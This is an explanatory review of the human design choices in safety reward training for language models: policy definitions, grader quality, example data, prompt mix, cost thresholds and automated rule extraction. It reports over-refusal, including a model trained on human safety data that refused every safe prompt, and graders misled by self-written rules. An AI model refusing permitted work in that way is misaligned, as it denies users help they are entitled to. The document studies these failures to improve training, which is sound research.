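People decide what counts as harm, write the rules, pick a grader and choose the ranked examples before an optimizer fits the weights, and the optimizer does not change those choices. Some of them affect the trained model about as much as the weights do. For comparison, replacing the fitted weights with hand-set ones raised over-refusal by 3.4 to 6.0 percentage points in Mu and colleagues' experiments.

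### What counts as harm

Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already discussed and agreed on a policy, and they treat its design as outside the scope of their work. Even their simplified policy makes choices that others might dispute. It tells the model to write a story whose main character commits suicide if a user asks for one, and to give a soft refusal if a user says that they want to end their own life. It treats the remark "American people are so dumb" as hate speech that calls for a hard refusal.

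*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) used five written policies from a benchmark called CoSApien. The policy for game developers allows threats and jokes aimed at a nationality, because games often tell stories about wars between countries, but forbids hateful content about religion, ethnicity, race or sex. Another policy, for an Arab publisher of children's books, forbids any mention of alcohol, pork or LGBTQ relationships. Ranked examples can't settle which of these policies is right, because the policy determines the ranking.

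Dai and colleagues gave their annotators harm categories that include both "controversial topics, politics" and terrorism, and a risk in any one category makes a response unsafe. A risky discussion of a divisive political topic gets the same label as help with a terrorist attack. Annotators can still rank the help with an attack as worse when they compare responses for harmlessness, but the cost model is trained to put both on the unsafe side of zero.

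### Which scores exist

An optimizer can only weight the scores that designers have defined. Under the policy of Mu and colleagues, a soft refusal should not provide resources such as web links. They therefore marked down a reply to a suicidal user for including a US hotline number, even though the number would help Americans. Adding a rule such as "gives a hotline for the user's country" would let the reward favor the right number over the wrong one, which no weighting of the existing rules can do.

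For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues took their 19 attributes from whatever ratings other projects had published:

| Dataset | Rated responses | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
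| Prometheus | 200,000 | a single score |
| Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | a judge model's score |
| Math-Preference | 2,400 | instruction-following (shared with UltraFeedback) |

The ratings behind the single safety attribute are just true or false, so a slur and a bomb recipe get the same rating in the training data. The gate can change how much safety counts overall, but it can't weight one kind of harm more heavily than another.

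Combining the datasets required further choices. HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 turns a 3 from HelpSteer into 0.75 and a 7 from UltraFeedback into 0.67. This doesn't account for whether the two sets of judges meant similar things by those ratings.

To correct for length, Wang and colleagues also had to choose a verbosity score, a measure of correlation and a reference dataset. They report results for only one version of the model, so it isn't clear how much any of these choices matters.

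### How good the grader is

Mu and colleagues measured the effect of their grader by trying four sizes. The smallest took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute to train as the largest. A ranking error in this table means that the fitted reward scored a worse response above the ideal one. All figures are percentages.

| | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's average accuracy | 43.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 93.6 |
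| Ranking errors, requests to answer | 32.7 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Ranking errors, soft refusals | 23.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ranking errors, hard refusals | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The smallest grader did worse than chance on yes/no questions, and some of the higher accuracies are less impressive than they look. When asked whether a response contained disallowed content, the smallest grader was right 7.4% of the time and the second-smallest 92.5%. These figures add up to almost 100%, and several other questions show the same pattern. The most likely explanation is that the smallest grader nearly always answered "yes", the second-smallest nearly always answered "no", and about 7% of the responses contained disallowed content. If so, the second-smallest grader's 92.5% doesn't show that it could recognize such content.

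Yet the fitted reward made few ranking errors on hard refusals even with the small grader. This is possible because the reward uses the grader's probability of "yes" instead of its final answer. A grader might give a bomb recipe a 30% chance of containing disallowed content and an apology a 1% chance. It would answer "no" both times, but the optimizer can still use the difference, so fitting can make up for some of a grader's faults.

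It helped less on requests that the model should answer. Even the largest grader was only 82.9% accurate at judging whether a response fully answered the request, its lowest accuracy on any question. Models trained with larger graders over-refused less but were about equally safe. A team that tested only for safety might not notice that its grader was too weak.

The researchers also had to spell out what the questions meant in the grader's instructions. They tested the grader on their 518 hand-labeled responses, looked at its mistakes, rewrote the instructions and tried again, often several times. Current models would probably need fewer rewrites, but someone would still have to decide where firm language becomes judgmental.

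### Which examples define "better"

The clearest example of how much the training data can matter is the model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data. The annotators' ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but the first language model trained with this reward model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, while getting a perfect score for safety.

This could happen even if the annotators' ratings were correct. The researchers had asked for varied responses but hadn't specified how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third did. Across all the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one, so a reward model could do fairly well just by favoring refusals. When the researchers checked the model's scores on safe prompts, refusals got almost as much reward as helpful answers.

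To fix this, they wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses with a refusal from the list. They then retrained the reward model, and the next language model no longer refused everything. That language model is the human-data model in the main comparison.

Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the rules directly penalize any refusal of a safe prompt during training. This advantage depends on software correctly labeling the prompt as safe. The weights could also have gone wrong in a similar way if the ranked examples for safe prompts had contained no refusals, but the designers thought to include them.

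The ranked examples also supplied the ideal responses for fine-tuning. The researchers tested how much this and other parts of the method contributed, using the smaller model from the comparison with hand-set weights. These are the results in percent, with the first two columns again labeled to match the paper's text:

| | Not unsafe | No over-refusal | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
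| Without fine-tuning on ideal responses | 95.8 | 88.8 | 61.7 |
| With fine-tuning, but no rules in the reward | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Rules alone as the reward on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 |

Leaving out the fine-tuning examples increased over-refusal by 4.9 points, about as much as switching to hand-set weights did. But the examples were not enough by themselves, because without the rules, reinforcement learning completely removed the refusal style the model had learned from the examples.

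Designers influence human judgments too. Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidate annotators against an answer key written by the researchers and kept 70 who matched at least 90% of it. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. This makes the data more consistent, but it also means that the "human preferences" in the data are partly the researchers' own. They did not require complete agreement, partly because that might have added more of their biases.

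### Which prompts the model practices on

In these methods, people choose the mix of training prompts, which works like another set of weights. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase its average reward over all prompts, so a type of request that appears twice as often has roughly twice the influence.

In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts that called for hard refusals and prompts that the model should answer. When they varied this ratio, they found a clear tradeoff between safety and over-refusal. Increasing the share of safety-related prompts in the whole training set made the model safer and improved the style of its refusals, but slightly increased over-refusal.

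Better weights can't fix a problem caused by having too few training prompts of one kind. At first, the model's soft refusals were often in the wrong style, even though the fitted reward ranked examples of them almost perfectly. The training set had only about a quarter as many prompts that called for soft refusals as prompts the model should answer. When the researchers added soft-refusal prompts until the two numbers were roughly equal, the style improved and the other safety measures did not get worse.

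In constrained training, the mix of prompts also affects how strict a cost limit is. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −8 on ordinary prompts and 2 on dangerous ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is −3, which just meets a threshold of −3. If 70% of the prompts are dangerous, the average is −1 and the same model exceeds the threshold. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix at the start of each of their three rounds, so a fixed threshold could become stricter or looser between rounds.

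### Adjusting the limit

The threshold didn't stay the same either. These are the main settings that Dai and colleagues used for the limit and its multiplier:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to −3 is a large change. Under the safety-label term of the cost model's loss, a cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a response is unsafe, and a cost of −3 to a 5% chance. The new learning rate also made the multiplier react about four times as fast.

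Even with a limit, the designers therefore still had to choose how strict to make it, the weight's starting value and how fast the weight changed. They also trained a new cost model in each round, so −3 may not have meant quite the same thing in the third round as in the second.

The effect of changing the threshold is hard to isolate because the training prompts and labels also changed between rounds. Dai and colleagues would have had to train a second-round model with the old threshold to separate these effects.

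### Extracting rules from preferences

Language models can already do some of this work. In RUBAS, for instance, GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria for each task, but within four dimensions and a set of templates that Loye and colleagues had designed.

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) derived the rules from preference data instead. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 256 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and told it which response was preferred. It explained each preference, turned its reasoning into rules and merged the duplicates, which typically left 1–2% of the original list. During training, Llama-3 8B checked whether a response satisfied each rule. The share of satisfied rules became an extra reward alongside the score from an ordinary reward model, so every rule had the same weight.

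The tests measured the quality of chat responses, not their safety. The model trained with the rules beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, while the best model trained without them did so in 16.8%. But Wang and Xiong had also multiplied the rule reward by ten, to make it comparable in size to the reward model's scores, and told the grader to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. In two versions that left out one or both of these additions, the win rate fell to 16.5% and 14.5%, so the model's whole advantage over the best alternative depended on choices made by hand.

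The extracted rules also reflect the preferences in the data, which here came from GPT-4. One rule is to "address ethical considerations, legal compliance, and recommend professional consultation when relevant." This conflicts with Mu and colleagues' policy that a hard refusal should not refer to laws or ethical codes or encourage the user to seek professional help. The designers have to notice the conflict and decide which rule to keep.

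### Recovering principles from a few comparisons

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach to find out which qualities a set of preferences reflects. A language model looks at each pair of outputs and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output." Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the method keeps those that most often predict the original choices.

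To test this, they took 65 comparisons from a dataset of human judgments and reversed every label, so that the worse response counted as the better one. Without any principles, GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed labels on only 27% of new pairs. With the extracted principles, they matched on 66%. In a repeat with 324 training pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can therefore discover preferences that differ from the model's, which makes it useful for finding biases, but it will also produce bad principles if the preferences are bad.

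Findeis and colleagues call their lists of principles "lossy" and point out that different lists can explain the same data. Two teams could therefore extract different principles from the same comparisons, and someone would have to choose between them. The default settings also drop any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs, to avoid overly specific ones. This could be a serious mistake for safety, because if only 2% of the comparisons concern weapons, a principle about weapons will be excluded even if it is the most important one.

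### Checking generated rules against human choices

Several newer methods test rules written by a language model before using them. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a set of rules only if a language model that follows it picks the response that matches the original label.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge and includes a similar check, which it calls a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rules for judging research reports. Only one of the three parts of its training reward, the check against human comparisons, depends directly on people's judgments of the reports.

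*C2* (2026) reports that rules a model writes for itself without special training can mislead the grader, which is a good reason to check them. An 8B model trained on both helpful and misleading rules did better, averaging 78.5% accuracy, which matched a grader of the same size using rules from a model four times larger.

But these checks treat the original choices as correct, so a rule that reproduces the annotators' biases will pass. They can catch a rule that misrepresents the annotators' preferences, but people still have to decide whether to follow those preferences.

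### Reward models that read the policy

Jiang and colleagues automate a different step with a reward model that reads the safety policy along with the conversation, so a team can change the policy without retraining the model. They trained it partly on policies with added categories, some of which made a safe response unsafe and others of which explicitly allowed it. They also had language models write stricter and looser versions of the same rule. A loose rule on violence might forbid only images of severed limbs, while a strict one might also forbid threats.

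The researchers kept a pair of versions only if a statistical test showed that the stricter one caught nearly everything the looser one did. Two of them inspected 100 of these pairs and found the intended order in 85.

The reward model adapted well to unfamiliar policies. On CoSApien, its F1 score was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. On DynaBench, which has longer and more complicated policies, the reward model's lead was smaller, at 75.8% against 73.4%.

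A further test shows what happens when the policy doesn't mention something. Jiang and colleagues took responses that broke exactly one rule and changed only that rule:

| Policy | Responses flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Forbids the content | 84.3% |
| No longer mentions it | 71.8% |
| Explicitly allows it | 13.5% |

Even with a rule deleted, the reward model still flagged most of the responses that broke it, apparently because it had learned common ideas about safety during training. Designers therefore can't rely on deleting a rule to stop the model from enforcing it. Nobody wrote this default into the policy, though it may well be sensible, since few people would want a model to permit bomb recipes because someone forgot a rule.

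Contradictions reveal similar defaults. When a policy both forbade and allowed the same content, the reward model flagged 83% of the responses about financial crime but only 9% of those that violated privacy. With only a clause forbidding the content, it flagged about 95% of both. Such a direct contradiction is an extreme case, but long policies can easily contain smaller conflicts, and the designers may not know how the reward model resolves them.

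Jiang and colleagues also used the reward model to train language models, multiplying its safety score by a separate helpfulness score. With one of their two training methods, the resulting models were less safe under all five policies than models trained with an ordinary Llama model as the safety judge, scoring 0.77 to 0.85 on safety compared with 0.87 to 0.94. They were more helpful, at 4.7 to 4.9 compared with 3.0 to 4.1, and did better on a measure that combines the two. Someone who cares more about safety could still reasonably prefer the models trained with the Llama judge, because the policy specifies what is unsafe but not how much helpfulness to give up for a safer model.

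### Does automation leave only the value choices?

An optimistic view is that people will soon have to make only the decisions that are about values, by writing a policy from which software would produce the rules, examples and weights. Some evidence supports this. Mu and colleagues can change a rule and refit the weights in minutes. A person who can't read several hundred thousand comparisons can still read and edit a short list of principles extracted from them. If a reward model takes the policy as input, a game developer and a children's publisher can use the same model with different policies on what to allow.

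The opposing view is that automation moves the other value choices into data and default settings, where people are less likely to notice them. A 10% cut-off can exclude rare harms, and a shortage of bad refusals in the data can lead to a reward that favors refusing everything. Mu and colleagues themselves warn that replacing human feedback with a language model's reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's biases, which they recommend measuring.

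So far, the evidence fits the second view better. In most of these studies, researchers found the important choices only when they removed a component, reversed the labels or trained a model that failed. These tests take fairly few resources compared with training a language model. A team whose reward model takes its written policy as input could delete each rule in turn, replace it with explicit permission, and see how the scores change. If deleting a rule barely changes the scores, the reward model's treatment of that issue comes from its training data rather than from the team's rule.
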